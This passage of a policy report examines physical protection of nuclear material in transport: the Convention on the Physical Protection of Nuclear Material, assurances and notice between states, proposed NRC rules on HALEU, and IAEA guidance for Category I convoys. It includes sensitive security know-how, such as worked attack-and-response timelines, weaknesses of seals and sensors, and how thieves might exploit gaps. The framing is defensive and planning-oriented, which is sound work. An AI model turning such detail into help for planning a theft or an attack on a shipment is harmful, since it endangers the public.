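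The NRC says the changes would give companies flexibility, reduce unnecessary burdens and help bring new reactors into use. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, condemned most of the wider proposal but called the provision on HALEU theft a "bright spot" that would strengthen security. Both can be true, because sites would have more freedom in choosing their methods but a harder target to meet. However, existing Category II licensees that comply with the current rules would not have to change anything, since the NRC says their approved plans already meet the new objectives. The public had until 27 July 2026 to comment.

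The proposal does little for shipments because it rewrites the paragraph on Category II material at fixed sites but leaves the paragraph on Category II material in transit unchanged. A fuel plant would have to delay thieves until help arrived, but trucks leaving the plant would still follow the existing requirements. The NRC proposed changes to its transport regulations in July 2026. According to Exchange Monitor's *NRC to make changes to nuclear material transportation regulations*, these would update the approval of packages for microreactors and new types of fuel.

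### A shipment from Japan

Shippers can do more than the category requires, and they seem to have done so in the largest HALEU shipment so far. In May 2026 NNSA announced the arrival of 1.7 tonnes from the Fast Critical Assembly, a closed Japanese research facility. NNSA's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) calls it the largest single international shipment of uranium in the agency's history. Even at 10 percent enrichment, the load would contain 170 kg of uranium-235, 17 times the Category II threshold.

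The *Pacific Grebe*, a ship built to carry nuclear materials, took the uranium across the ocean on its way to the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, Britain's armed police force for nuclear sites and materials, assisted with logistics and security. The convention would not have required escorts. But two governments arranged this transfer as a nonproliferation project and used a specialist carrier accustomed to guarded cargoes, so it is weak evidence of the security a fuel company would buy for routine commercial deliveries.

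### A definition and a research project

NTI wants the revision of INFCIRC/225 to address HALEU, and singles out transport and insiders as areas that need guidance. Its February 2026 proposal begins with a definition of HALEU, since at least two are in use. The American Nuclear Society counts uranium enriched to above 5 and below 20 percent, while Kemp and colleagues start at 10 percent. The difference affects protection because uranium at 8 percent never rises above Category III. NTI also wants the recommendations to explain how protecting HALEU differs from protecting other material, both at sites and in transport.

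To find out what the difference should be, NTI suggests that the IAEA set up a coordinated research project with regulators, operators and technical support organizations. Participants would work through scenarios of theft, diversion and sabotage for different enrichments, quantities and forms of fuel, from fabrication through storage to transport. They would assess how attractive the material is to an adversary, what harm could follow, and where particular facilities or activities are vulnerable. The results would inform the categories, the protection measures and states' design basis threats.

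This project seems a better way to set the threshold than adopting 20 kg, or keeping it at infinity, based on one published calculation. A form of fuel that thieves would struggle to process might warrant a higher threshold than plain metal. However, the project could not settle the weapons question with open information, and states with weapons laboratories may not share what they know. Drafting of the new INFCIRC/225 is also due to end in February 2027, a year after NTI published the idea, and a study on this scale would probably take longer. Its findings might have to go into the IAEA's lower-level guides, which NTI notes can be updated more quickly.

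### Who can move the line

The convention's 20 percent line is in an annex that is part of the treaty, so moving it takes an amendment. The last amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. INFCIRC/225 needs no ratification, but its current revision will still take about ten years. If member states added a Category I threshold for HALEU to INFCIRC/225, they would be recommending more protection than the treaty requires, which the treaty allows.

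A national regulator can act alone, either by moving the category boundary for its own licensees or by requiring more of every licensee in Category II. Even this can be slow. NRC staff raised the idea of new material categories with their commissioners in 2009, and the 2026 proposal still uses the old ones. A national rule also applies only within that country, so a country that requires escorts for a tonne of HALEU has to persuade the next country on the route to provide them. The American Nuclear Society prefers an international decision, which would avoid these differences between national rules, but at the pace of the last amendment, a threshold agreed in 2027 would take effect around 2038.

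## The convention: assurances and notice between states

A cargo's category determines the level of protection it needs, and the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) specifies which government must ensure it. The convention's transport duties apply to "international nuclear transport", which it defines as the carriage of nuclear material that is intended to leave the state where the journey starts. The transport begins when the material leaves the shipper's facility and ends when it arrives at the receiver's facility in the destination state. A truck driving from a fuel plant to a port in the same country is therefore already in international transport if its cargo is going abroad.

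A truck trip between two sites in one country is not international transport, whatever the truck carries. But if a party to the convention sends material from one part of its territory to another through international waters or airspace, it must give that material the same protection as an international shipment. This would apply to a flight from California to Hawaii.

### Territory, ships and aircraft

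Article 3 requires each party to take appropriate steps to protect material in international transport at the levels in Annex I. The duty covers material on the party's territory and material on a ship or aircraft under its jurisdiction, but the latter only if the ship or aircraft is carrying it to or from that party. The party acts within its national law and must ensure protection only "as far as practicable".

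The condition on ships leaves a gap. Suppose a ship registered in Panama carries plutonium from France to Japan. On the open sea the ship is under Panama's jurisdiction, but Panama has no duty under Article 3 because the ship is not sailing to or from Panama. France and Japan have no duty there either, because the ship is not under their jurisdiction. Protection for most of the voyage has to come from something other than Article 3, as it does on any stretch of a route that runs through a state outside the convention.

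### Assurances and advance notice

Article 4 deals with this through assurances. An assurance is an undertaking, which a government must have received before it allows a shipment, that the material will be protected at the Annex I level during the international transport. The duty to get one falls on different states depending on the route:

| Route | Who needs an assurance | Before what |
|---|---|---|
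| Party to party | The exporting party, or the importing party if the two agree on it | Export |
| Party to non-party | The exporting party | Export |
| Non-party to party | The importing party | Import |
| Non-party to non-party, through a party | The transit party, "as far as practicable" | Transit |

A party importing from another party doesn't need a second assurance, because the first one already covers the whole journey. Article 4 doesn't apply to a shipment between two non-parties that avoids every party's territory and ports.

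The words "as far as practicable" weaken the transit rule. The rules for exports and imports have no such qualifier, so those shipments may not go ahead without an assurance. But a transit state that asked two non-parties for assurances and got no answer could arguably let the cargo through and still comply. The need for this qualifier is hard to see, since the transit state could keep the cargo out.

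Transit here means crossing a state by land or internal waterway, or entering one of its airports or seaports. Aircraft that fly over a state without landing and ships that only pass through its territorial sea are not in transit. The IAEA also says that arrangements for advance notice should not affect the navigation rights of ships and aircraft under international law.

The party responsible for getting the assurance must also identify the states the material is expected to transit and inform them in advance. Article 4 sets no minimum notice period and doesn't specify what the notice must contain. It also doesn't require the transit state's consent, though that state can still refuse entry under its own law. If the importing party takes over getting the assurance, the duty to inform transit states appears to move with it.

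The IAEA's 2015 transport guide goes further by recommending that the shipping state also obtain the transit state's cooperation in protecting the cargo and responding to attempted theft or sabotage. For Category III cargoes, which normally travel with ordinary commercial carriers, it recommends that the shipper or carrier find out whether the states on the route have their own notification rules.

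### What Annex I requires

An assurance refers to the levels in Annex I, so it can promise no more than the annex contains. *Levels of Physical Protection to Be Applied in International Transport* has one set of levels for storage along the way and another for movement:

| Material | In storage along the way | On the move |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, over 500 kg | None specified | Advance notice with the mode of transport and expected arrival time; confirmation of receipt |
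| Category III | An area with controlled access | Prior arrangements among sender, receiver and carrier; prior agreement on the time, place and procedure for handing over responsibility |
| Category II | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a barrier with few, controlled entrances, or equivalent protection | Same as Category III |
| Category I | Same as Category II, plus access only for people of established trustworthiness, and guards in close communication with response forces | Same as Categories II and III, plus constant surveillance by escorts and close communication with response forces |

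The annex expressly requires notice only for natural uranium (excluding ore), the least dangerous material in the table. The other materials probably need no separate notice because the receiver has already agreed on the time and place of the handover. However, this agreement is between "natural or legal persons", usually companies, so Annex I alone would not require anyone to tell a transit government about a shipment of plutonium. Notice to transit governments depends on Article 4.

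The convention sets different storage requirements for Categories II and III but the same transport requirements, so a tonne of HALEU can travel on the same terms as 16 g of plutonium. INFCIRC/225 and its guides do distinguish between the two categories in transport, for instance by calling for a transport security plan for Category II.

The requirements for Category I are also loose. The annex doesn't set a minimum number of escorts, require them to carry weapons or limit how long a response force may take to arrive. Two unarmed people in a following car with a reliable line to the police might satisfy its literal wording. In *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010) describe the convention's provisions as high level and mainly about what to protect rather than how. The three worked for Australia's nuclear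 safeguards office, which administers the country's supply agreements.

### Six kilograms from A to C

Suppose state A, a party to the convention, sells fresh research reactor fuel to state C, which has never joined. The fuel contains 6 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, so it is Category I. It travels by truck through state B, which is also a party.

1. Before A authorizes the export, its government must have received an assurance that the fuel will have Category I protection all the way to the receiver's facility in C. For the road through B, A can rely on B's own duty under Article 3. C has no such duty, so for the last leg A needs an undertaking from C's government.
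2. Before the truck sets off, the sender, receiver and carrier must have made their arrangements, including where and how responsibility changes hands.
3. Before the truck enters B, A must inform B that the fuel is coming. A doesn't have to inform the IAEA or any state off the route.
4. While the truck is in B, B must protect it at the Category I level as far as practicable. B needs no assurance of its own, because the transit rule applies only when neither the sending nor the receiving state is a party.
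5. Once the truck is in C, the fuel's protection depends on C's own laws and on whatever C promised A.

A can't ask C to take over getting the assurance, because only an importing state that is a party to the convention may take on that responsibility. If C joined, A would still need an assurance, but C's membership might count as one.

If B had not joined the convention, A would need an undertaking from B as well as C, and would still have to inform B in advance. If B were a party but A were not, both ends of the route would be outside the convention, so B would have to seek assurances itself and inform any further states on the route.

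### If the cargo is stolen

Article 5 requires parties to give each other a point of contact. The 1979 text also required them to name a central authority responsible for coordinating recovery, but the amended text requires only the contact. Representatives of the parties meet regularly in Vienna and held their tenth such meeting in November 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

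After a theft, or a credible threat of one, a party must as soon as possible inform the states that appear to be concerned and, where appropriate, the IAEA. Parties must then help "any State that so requests" to recover the material, "to the maximum feasible extent", and ensure the return of stolen material that they recover. If thieves robbed the truck in B, C could therefore ask B and other parties for help even though C had never joined.

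If they robbed it ten kilometres inside C, the convention would not oblige C to tell anyone. A would have to rely on its agreement with C, so a clause requiring immediate notice of theft is well worth negotiating.

Under Article 7, parties must make a list of acts punishable under national law. It includes:

- theft, robbery, embezzlement and fraud involving nuclear material
- demanding nuclear material by force or intimidation
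- possessing, moving or using it without authority in a way that is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage
- threatening to use it to cause such harm, or to steal it in order to coerce someone
- attempting these crimes or taking part in them

The penalties must reflect the "grave nature" of the offences, but the convention sets no minimum sentence. A party must establish jurisdiction over crimes committed on its territory, on ships or aircraft registered there, or by its nationals. If a suspect is found in a party's territory, that state must extradite the suspect or submit the case to its prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". Thieves who robbed the truck in B would risk trial in any state that has joined. They would be safer in C, which has not joined, unless C had its own extradition treaty with B.

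### What counts as an assurance

The convention doesn't define an assurance, prescribe a form for it or name the official who has to sign it. The nearest thing to an explanation is in the IAEA's 2015 guide, which draws on INFCIRC/225. Before authorizing a shipment, the shipping state should ensure that every other state involved is prepared to accept responsibility for protecting it. The guide lists four ways to do so:

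- verifying that all the states are parties to the convention
- concluding formal agreements that protection will follow international agreements
- obtaining formal declarations that protection will follow internationally accepted guidelines
- ensuring that licences or authorizations with suitable protection arrangements have been issued

Checking whether a state is on the convention's list of parties takes a few minutes. Being on the list shows that the state has accepted a duty, but not whether its police could stop a robbery. An agreement lets the shipping state settle details, such as who responds to an attack and how quickly each side reports trouble. A declaration is a promise by one side, which can make it as general as it likes. The shipping state may learn the most about a particular cargo from a licence, if the licence contains specific measures and somebody enforces them.

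In the example, A can't use the first method because C is not a party. In any case, the guide recommends that for Category I material the states concerned agree in writing on who is responsible for protection. It adds that using armed guards requires written agreements that all the states accept in advance, and that companies probably can't conclude these on their own.

None of the four methods requires an inspection. Article 6 also limits the information that A can get from other parties. Parties must protect information they receive in confidence, and they don't have to provide information if doing so would break their own laws or endanger their security or the protection of the material. These limits are reasonable, because a description of guards and routes would help a thief, but they also allow a party to give an assurance without explaining what it is based on.

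States have no agreed test for when an assurance is good enough, and no inspectorate checks assurances. Parties must inform the IAEA's Director General, the convention's depositary, of the laws that put the convention into effect, but they don't have to report on how well they guard shipments. The IAEA sends missions on physical protection to states that invite them, and it completed just five in the year to June 2025. A party that believes another has broken the convention can demand negotiations and then arbitration or a case at the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out of arbitration and the court when they join. The exporting government therefore has to judge assurances for itself, and assessing whether its trust is justified takes evidence from visits to foreign sites.

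### Stricter terms from suppliers

Suppliers can make up for some of this through their own contracts and treaties. According to Everton and colleagues, all of Australia's bilateral agreements for supplying uranium require both sides to apply the recommendations in INFCIRC/225 to the material covered. US and Canadian agreements have similar provisions.

These clauses also last longer than an assurance under Article 4, which covers only the transport. If A had such an agreement with C, C would have to protect the fuel to the INFCIRC/225 standard in its reactor building as well as on the road.

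Many agreements name INFCIRC/225 as the standard, but some also let the supplier check or consult on compliance. Everton and colleagues cite an arrangement between the United States and India on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. The arrangement provides for visits to listed plants, where visitors may observe the perimeter and entrances, see the central alarm station and complete a confidential joint report. This is much closer to a test of compliance than anything in the convention, although it applies to plants and not shipments.

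The IAEA kept more practical detail in Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225 than a Recommendations document called for, partly because so many agreements use it and suppliers needed a text specific enough to hold a buyer to. Everton and colleagues warned that if a later revision dropped this detail, suppliers might have to add the implementing guides to their agreements. Those guides may be too prescriptive to serve as treaty obligations.

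Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, supplier and recipient should agree on levels of protection, based on the same three categories, and define clearly who is responsible during transport. The guidelines are not a treaty and can't bind a buyer directly, but member governments refuse to license an export until the buyer accepts the terms. This gives a buyer outside the convention a strong reason to accept them.

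### The 2005 amendment

The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005), as the amended text is called, mainly adds a duty to protect nuclear material and facilities at home. Each party must have laws on physical protection, an authority to carry them out, and measures to prevent theft and sabotage, recover missing material and limit the radiological harm from sabotage. A state may exempt material if it reasonably decides that the material does not need this protection, given its nature, quantity and attractiveness to thieves. The 1979 text already applied its rules on crime and recovery to domestic material, but its protection levels applied only to international transport.

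Parties must also apply twelve Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". These include the graded approach and defence in depth (several layers of protection that an attacker has to overcome). Experts compiled the principles from Revision 4 of INFCIRC/225, and the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted them in 2001.

Principle B matters most for shipments. It extends a state's responsibility for adequate protection to international transport until that responsibility is "properly transferred" to another state. For the plutonium on the Panamanian ship, France would remain responsible on the open sea until Japan or another state took over. The principle is less exact than Article 3, but it ties responsibility to the cargo rather than to the ship's country of registration.

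The amendment also added crimes that parties must punish: smuggling nuclear material across a border, attacking a nuclear facility, and organizing or knowingly contributing to such offences by a group. A state can no longer refuse extradition solely because it considers the crime political, though it may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to persecute someone for reasons such as religion or ethnic origin. If saboteurs attack a facility or shipment, the state where it happens must inform other states likely to be affected by radiation.

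The amendment left Articles 3 and 4 and the protection levels in Annex I unchanged. The rules on assurances and notice therefore still date from 1979 and are the same for all parties, whether or not they have accepted the amendment. The amendment also kept the exclusion of military material, which covers fuel for naval reactors as well as weapons. The parties only record an understanding that such material gets "stringent physical protection".

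According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025), the convention had 165 parties in July 2025, of which 138 had also joined the amendment and 27 had joined only the original convention. The list in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* includes nearly every country with a nuclear power plant, but not Iran.

The amended convention required a review conference five years after the amendment took effect, and the parties held it in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. The Arms Control Association's *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty* (2022) reports that 106 of the 129 parties at the time took part. They reviewed how states were implementing the convention and concluded that its preamble, articles and annexes were still adequate. A majority of parties can call further conferences at intervals of at least five years.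 The second conference is due in April 2027.

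## A Category I shipment from planning to receipt

The convention requires escorts for Category I material in transit but does not specify their number, equipment or type of vehicle. Most of these details are in Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225, which the IAEA published in 2011 as *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*. The rest are in the transport guides of 2015 and 2024.

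The example is again the research reactor fuel going from state A through B to C. It contains 6 kg of uranium-235 in HEU and travels by truck. The steps below describe the trip as if everyone followed the recommendations. No recommendation is compulsory until a state writes it into a law, a licence or an agreement.

### Who protects the fuel where

A, B and C first agree in writing on who is responsible for the fuel, which forces would respond to an attack in each country, and how the governments will keep each other informed while the truck is moving.

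The agreement also fixes the points where responsibility passes from one state to the next, so that a state is responsible for the shipment at every stage. On land the point is the border. For air cargo, according to the IAEA's 2015 guide, it is normally where workers load or unload the aircraft, regardless of where the aircraft is registered. At sea there is no obvious point, so the states have to choose one.

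Armed guards make the negotiations harder, because guards who can legally carry rifles in State A may be committing a crime once they enter State B. The two states can agree to let A's guards in with their weapons, or B's guards can take over at the border. The IAEA warns shippers to allow enough time for these negotiations but gives no standard lead time.

### Thinking like the attackers

Each state assesses who might attack the shipment and with what. A country with strong intelligence services can look for specific plots against nuclear cargoes, while others may have to work from general information about crime and unrest. Because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack, analysts sometimes assume that one will happen and assess only its consequences.

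The shipper or carrier then carries out a vulnerability assessment, which tests the planned protection against those attackers. In its 2024 guidance, the IAEA suggests doing this from the attackers' side:

1. Look for weaknesses in the convoy, the route, the security system and the people involved.
2. List every task the attackers have to complete, from the start of the attack.
3. Work out how they would do each task and how long it would take.
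4. Repeat this for several different plans of attack.

People with a background in policing or intelligence help write these scenarios, which may include diversions, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. The times should come from tests where possible. Checking that a sensor sends an alarm is not enough, because the sensor can still miss a careful intruder. The most demanding test is a force-on-force exercise, in which a trained team plays the attackers.

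The results can differ between parts of the trip. A truck on a motorway, the same truck at a fuel station and a package hanging from a crane are different targets, and the police may be five minutes away at one point and an hour away at the next.

### Minutes of delay and minutes of response

An example with invented numbers shows how a shipper might check that the barriers will hold until help arrives. Suppose tests suggest that attackers would need:

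- 3 minutes to stop the convoy and drive back the guards
- 14 minutes to break into the cargo compartment
- 8 minutes to free the package from its fastenings
- 5 minutes to move it to another vehicle and leave

That makes 30 minutes. The crew raise the alarm as soon as the attack starts. The control centre takes 2 minutes to confirm it, and the response force arrives 20 minutes later, with 8 minutes to spare.

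If the road passes through a valley that the response force would need 40 minutes to reach, help would arrive 42 minutes into an attack there, 12 minutes too late. The shipper can choose another route or add barriers that delay the attackers by more than 12 additional minutes. It can also have a response force follow the convoy at a reasonable distance, as the IAEA recommends for remote stretches. A force 10 minutes behind would arrive 12 minutes into the attack.

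Sensor placement matters as much as the strength of the door. Suppose the truck is parked for the night near a police station, 20 minutes from the same response force, and thieves reach it unseen. If the only sensor is on the package, the alarm sounds after they have spent 14 minutes getting through the door. They need another 13 minutes and help needs 22, so they get away. If a sensor detected the first cut into the same door, the thieves would still need 27 minutes when the alarm sounded, and the response force would arrive in time.

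All these numbers are estimates, so a margin of a few minutes is small. The largest uncertainty may be how many guards survive the first moments of an attack. If many do, they can hold off the attackers themselves and the barriers matter less, but the IAEA notes that the barriers have to provide far more time if only a few survive. The response force must also be strong enough to defeat the attackers when it arrives, and comparing times doesn't show whether it is.

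### The transport security plan

The shipper or carrier writes the results into the transport security plan. The model outline in the IAEA's 2015 guide has three parts. One covers administration, such as responsibilities, training and background checks on staff. Another describes the shipment: the material, packages, vehicles, routes, communications, and checks before departure. The last covers the response to emergencies and attacks.

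Much of the plan sets out who has authority. It names the people who may start, delay, cancel or interrupt the trip. It also states when command passes from the convoy leader to the commander of the response force, because two people giving orders during an attack could waste the time that the barriers were built to gain.

The plan must also cover ordinary trouble, with a spare vehicle and driver, heavy towing equipment, and "safe havens" along the road where the convoy can shelter. Under IAEA guidance, if new information points to an imminent threat, the convoy switches to an alternative route that the authorities have already approved. If an obstacle such as a fallen tree blocks the road, the convoy makes a short detour, reports it to the control centre and returns to the planned route as soon as it can.

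The competent authority, usually the nuclear regulator, examines the plan. For a Category I shipment, it must be satisfied that guards or response forces could intervene before thieves got away with the material. It can send the plan back, ask for a closer study of a stopping place, or order an exercise. A plan may cover a series of similar shipments, but the shipper should reassess it for each one.

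Even after the authority approves the plan, a Category I shipment needs a separate authorization before it can leave. The authority bases this decision on the latest intelligence and, where appropriate, a new review of the route, and it can attach conditions or postpone the trip. This second decision seems worthwhile because the route may become unsafe in the months after approval, for example if a riot breaks out.

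### Telling people without telling everyone

By now many people need to know about the fuel, including the receiver, the carriers, regulators in three countries, the guards, the control centre, and police in every district on the route. Informing each of them helps protect the shipment but also makes a leak more likely. The route and timing are the most valuable facts for an attacker, who could use them to plan an ambush.

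The guidance deals with this by limiting what each person learns. Whoever writes the plan can split it into separate documents and give each organization only the parts it needs. A police district in B, for example, might be told when the convoy will cross its area and which radio channels to use, but not the rest of the route or the design of the truck. The vulnerability assessment goes to the fewest people, because it in effect lists the best ways to attack the shipment.

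Splitting the plan also helps because some facts can be dangerous only when combined. The IAEA gives the quantity, date and route of a shipment as an example. It advises protecting a combined document at the level of its most sensitive item. It also advises sending the plan to the regulator only by secure means, such as encrypted email, a secure courier or hand delivery.

Anyone given details of a shipment in advance first undergoes a background check, which is stricter for people with more access. States should punish leaks severely enough to deter them. All the states involved in an international shipment have to protect the information to the same standard, since a leak in one would undo the precautions in the others.

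Shippers also vary their routes and times so that nobody can predict the next trip from the last one. This conflicts with the need for punctuality, because the receiver and the relief guards at the border have to be ready when the truck arrives. Shippers can probably meet both needs by picking an irregular date during planning and then keeping to it strictly.

The IAEA says that as few people as necessary should know about a shipment in advance, but it gives no figure, and it would be hard to set one that suited every route. Too much secrecy can also be dangerous. Armed guards might mistake an unannounced inspection on the road for an attack, so the IAEA prefers announced inspections or exercises in such cases.

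### Notice, searches and locks

Before departure, the shipper or carrier tells the receiver how and when the fuel will arrive and exactly where the handover will take place. The competent authority gets notice as well. The receiver must then confirm that it is ready. Without this step, a truck could reach C when nobody was authorized to open the gate, and the fuel would have to wait outside the site's protection.

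Staff search the truck immediately before loading and again before it leaves, looking for signs of tampering and for anything someone has attached to the vehicle or package. Between the search and the loading, the truck stays under guard or in a secure area so that no one can tamper with it after the search. For Category I, security staff also inspect the equipment, supplies and personal belongings that go on board. The shipper or carrier tests the tracking and communications equipment and confirms to the authority that it works.

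The packages travel in a closed vehicle or container secured with high-security locks. The rest of the door must be as strong as the locks, or thieves will attack a weaker part, such as the hinges. A package weighing more than 2,000 kg may travel on an open vehicle, but for Category I it then needs extra protection, such as more guards, and several locking mechanisms that require two different keys held by different people.

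Dividing the keys protects the fuel from the people guarding it. The driver can hold one set and the escort team another, or the shipper can send the keys to the receiver separately. A corrupt driver then can't open the cargo alone, though two people working together still could.

### Why a seal is not a guard

A seal shows whether someone has opened a package or door. Transport safety rules already require every package of nuclear material to have a seal or similar feature. Each seal should have its own number, and the company should record when staff attach, remove or destroy it. If the company doesn't track its spare seals, an insider could open a package and reseal it with one.

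Most seals reveal a theft only when someone looks at them. If thieves break a seal at one in the morning and the next check is at seven, they have a six-hour lead. The broken seal may be useful evidence for the police, but it does not give guards more time to stop the theft. This is why the IAEA warns shippers not to treat seals as a substitute for intrusion detection or surveillance.

Some electronic seals send an alarm as soon as someone opens the door or tampers with the seal. Electronic seals cost more than mechanical ones, require more training, and add a target for hackers. Someone still has to check, in person or by camera, whether an alarm is real. Thieves can also drive away with the whole truck without breaking a seal, then open it where they can work undisturbed.

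Guards watch the packages or the locked compartment continuously, and with particular care when the truck is stopped. Vehicle alarms support the guards. For Category I shipments, the alarms should have backups, and the control centre should be able to monitor them.

### The convoy and its guards

Guards accompany every Category I shipment from before loading until after unloading. In each truck that carries material, a guard or crew member with security duties rides beside the driver. Each truck also has at least one separate escort vehicle with guards, so the smallest road convoy has two vehicles. The IAEA also suggests at least two people in every vehicle, so that either could notice and respond if the other did something wrong. The smallest convoy would then have four people.

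Beyond this, the number of guards depends on the threat and the number of trucks. An unmarked car may drive some distance ahead to look for trouble, or an aircraft may watch the road.

The IAEA encourages states to arm the guards as far as their laws permit. Where the law doesn't permit it, other measures have to compensate, such as extra barriers on the outside of the truck or around the cargo, and non-lethal agents that incapacitate attackers. The IAEA's 2024 guidance describes devices that fill the cargo space with sticky foam or tangled wire, and others that disorient people with smoke, loud alarms or strobe lights. If such measures replace something in the approved plan, the shipper has to show that the protection is as good as before, and the authority has to agree.

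Foam and steel barriers probably cannot replace armed guards everywhere. Unarmed guards can report an attack but do little to stop it, so the barriers must protect the fuel until help comes. This may work on a road near a large police station. In the hypothetical valley, where help is 40 minutes away, the shipment would need a very strong truck or an armed force travelling behind it.

Armour around the cab helps the crew survive, and armour around the cargo slows thieves, but both add weight. Designers therefore have to choose a chassis that can carry the armour and the heaviest expected load and still drive properly.

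A Category I truck should also have a device that immobilizes it. According to the IAEA's 2015 guide, one person in the cab should be able to operate it, and it should take effect within seconds. Getting the truck moving again should then take skilled mechanics longer than the response force needs to arrive, and attackers shouldn't be able to shorten this time by threatening the crew. The 2024 guidance allows for systems that an escort vehicle or the control centre can trigger remotely, including some that release the truck after a set time. That time would have to be longer than the slowest response on the route, or attackers could wait for the truck to be released.

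In an attack, the convoy tries to keep moving and bring the cargo to a secure place, even if this means leaving a disabled vehicle behind and dividing the guards. The crew should immobilize the truck only when attackers are about to gain control. They may have only seconds to recognize that moment, so they need to practise the decision in advance.

The convoy avoids stops where it can. If it needs to stop overnight, it uses a secure place that the authority has approved as part of the plan, and the crew immobilize the truck or park it in a locked and guarded building. If the convoy has to make an unexpected long stop, the material needs the same protection it would have in storage, as far as practicable at the roadside.

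### The transport control centre

The truck crew, guards and response forces need continual two-way voice contact with one another, and the shipper and receiver may be included too. For Category I shipments, the communication systems must be secure and have backups. A backup helps only if the same fault can't disable both systems. Two mobile phones on one network would both fail in a tunnel or under jamming, while a phone and a satellite radio are less likely to fail together.

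Staff at the transport control centre track the position and condition of the shipment, warn the driver about accidents or demonstrations ahead, and call the response force if there is an attack. The convoy commander reports to them frequently, including at each overnight stop and each handover. If a report doesn't arrive, the staff have a reason to check on the convoy even if no one has raised an alarm.

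Satellite tracking can show within moments that a truck has left its route. But attackers can jam or fake the signal, and they may be able to use it to find the truck. The centre therefore needs other ways to locate the convoy, such as voice reports. Drivers can also use secret code words to tell the centre that they are calling under duress, even while saying that everything is fine.

Attackers could leave the convoy without coordination by disabling the centre, so the centre has guards or access controls, alarms, an emergency power supply, protection against cyber-attack, and staff who have passed background checks. It should keep working during an attack of the kind the state expects.

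In 2015 the IAEA recommended a control centre for Category I and asked states to consider one for Category II. By 2024 it recommended one for both. If the government and the operator each have a centre, they need arrangements for sharing information. For the trip from A to C, it would also help if the states settled in their agreement which centre leads in each country.

### By rail, sea or air

On a train, the guards travel close to the wagon carrying the material, for instance in the next carriage with cameras pointed at the cargo. They need a way to talk to the driver. The train should make as few stops as possible between origin and destination.

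A ship with Category I material carries no other cargo except nuclear material of other categories. Before loading, security staff search the whole ship, the dockside next to it and the hull below the waterline. The guards' commanders work from a reinforced control room, preferably near the ship's centre line, where an attack from outside is less likely to disable it. The ship avoids calling at ports on the way. The IAEA says its control centre should be in the country where the ship is registered.

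Category I material sent by air travels as the only cargo on a freight aircraft. Flying shortens the time in transit, but trucks usually have to carry the material to and from the airports. The package is briefly outside a protected vehicle during each transfer, so a faster route can be less safe.

### Handover and receipt

At each border, the convoy follows the procedure in the agreement. The outgoing guards should not leave until the incoming ones have taken over, and signed records show who had custody of the fuel and when.

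When the truck reaches the reactor site in C, the receiver checks the packages, locks and seals, makes sure nothing is missing, and accepts the fuel at once. The receiver informs the shipper, and a person named in the plan reports the arrival and the completed handover to the control centre.

If the truck doesn't arrive within the agreed time, the receiver alerts the shipper, the carrier and the authorities. A carrier who suspects during the trip that a package is missing has to start searching immediately and notify the authorities. If the package is found in another country, that country leads the recovery.

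After a successful trip, the shipper or carrier reviews the plan and how the shipment went, and reports to the authority. The IAEA suggests including the regulator and perhaps the police in the review. Even a fault that had no consequences, such as a radio that failed for ten minutes, could matter on the next trip. The shipper has to correct such faults, or compensate for them, before the next shipment.

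### What changes in Categories II and III

Shipments in the lower categories go through many of the same steps with fewer precautions. The table follows the 2015 guide and shows the measures for road transport.

| | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receiver and authority get advance notice | Same, and receiver confirms readiness before departure | Same as Category II |
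| Plan approval | State may require a plan, which can be generic | Plan required, normally with approval | Approval after detailed examination, plus separate authorization to depart |
| Guards | Optional; driver or crew can watch the cargo | Encouraged for surveillance; armed if the threat justifies it and the law permits | On every shipment; armed where the law permits |
| Tracking | Consider periodic checks, such as barcode scans | Consider continuous tracking | Continuous tracking by a control centre |
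| Communication | Means of calling for help from the vehicle | Continual two-way voice contact | Same, with secure and redundant channels |
| Vehicle | Ordinary commercial vehicle, locked where practicable | Vehicle for this shipment only, with measures to delay thieves | Same, preferably built to resist attack, with an immobilizer and a separate guard vehicle |

Staffing increases most from Category II to Category I, where guards go from encouraged to standard, but planning increases most from Category III to Category II. A Category III package can share a van with other goods, and the driver may leave it briefly to make a delivery. The commercial carrier may also have to share shipment details with outsiders, for example to book a ferry, which the IAEA accepts because the risk is lower.

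### Fixed rules or a required result

A regulator can impose these measures as a list, which is called the prescriptive approach. The regulator does most of the work because it has to decide in advance what each category needs. The shipper then shows in its plan that every measure is in place. The IAEA considers this approach particularly suitable where both the threat and the possible consequences are low, such as for Category III shipments in a stable country.

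Under the alternative, the performance-based approach, the regulator sets a required result and leaves the method to the shipper. A rule that every truck must have a door of a certain thickness might demand more than necessary near the police station and too little in the invented valley. A performance-based rule could instead require that help arrive before the thieves can leave. The shipper would then have to deal with the valley, but could choose a stronger truck, another road or a closer response force.

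But the authorities need longer to assess each proposal under the performance-based approach, and a regulator without its own experts would largely have to trust the shipper's calculations. A shipper under commercial pressure could be tempted to assume that thieves would take longer, and police would arrive sooner, than is realistic.

Many states therefore combine the two, according to the IAEA. A state can use a different approach for each category. It can also let the shipper choose from a list of measures for each function, provided the whole system meets the objective, or it can require a minimum set of measures from everyone and add a performance test.

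For Category I, combining a performance test with a minimum list of required measures looks the safest. A list alone is unreliable because response times vary too much along a route, while a performance test depends on estimates that may be wrong. The minimum list keeps the second vehicle and its guards in the convoy even when the shipper's calculations suggest they are unnecessary.

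## United States rules, and what visits to foreign sites found

The American rules for Category I shipments combine a list of minimum measures with a performance test. They apply to companies and institutions that hold NRC licences, while DOE protects its own material under its own orders. The rules on physical protection are in Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and those on exports and imports are in Part 110.

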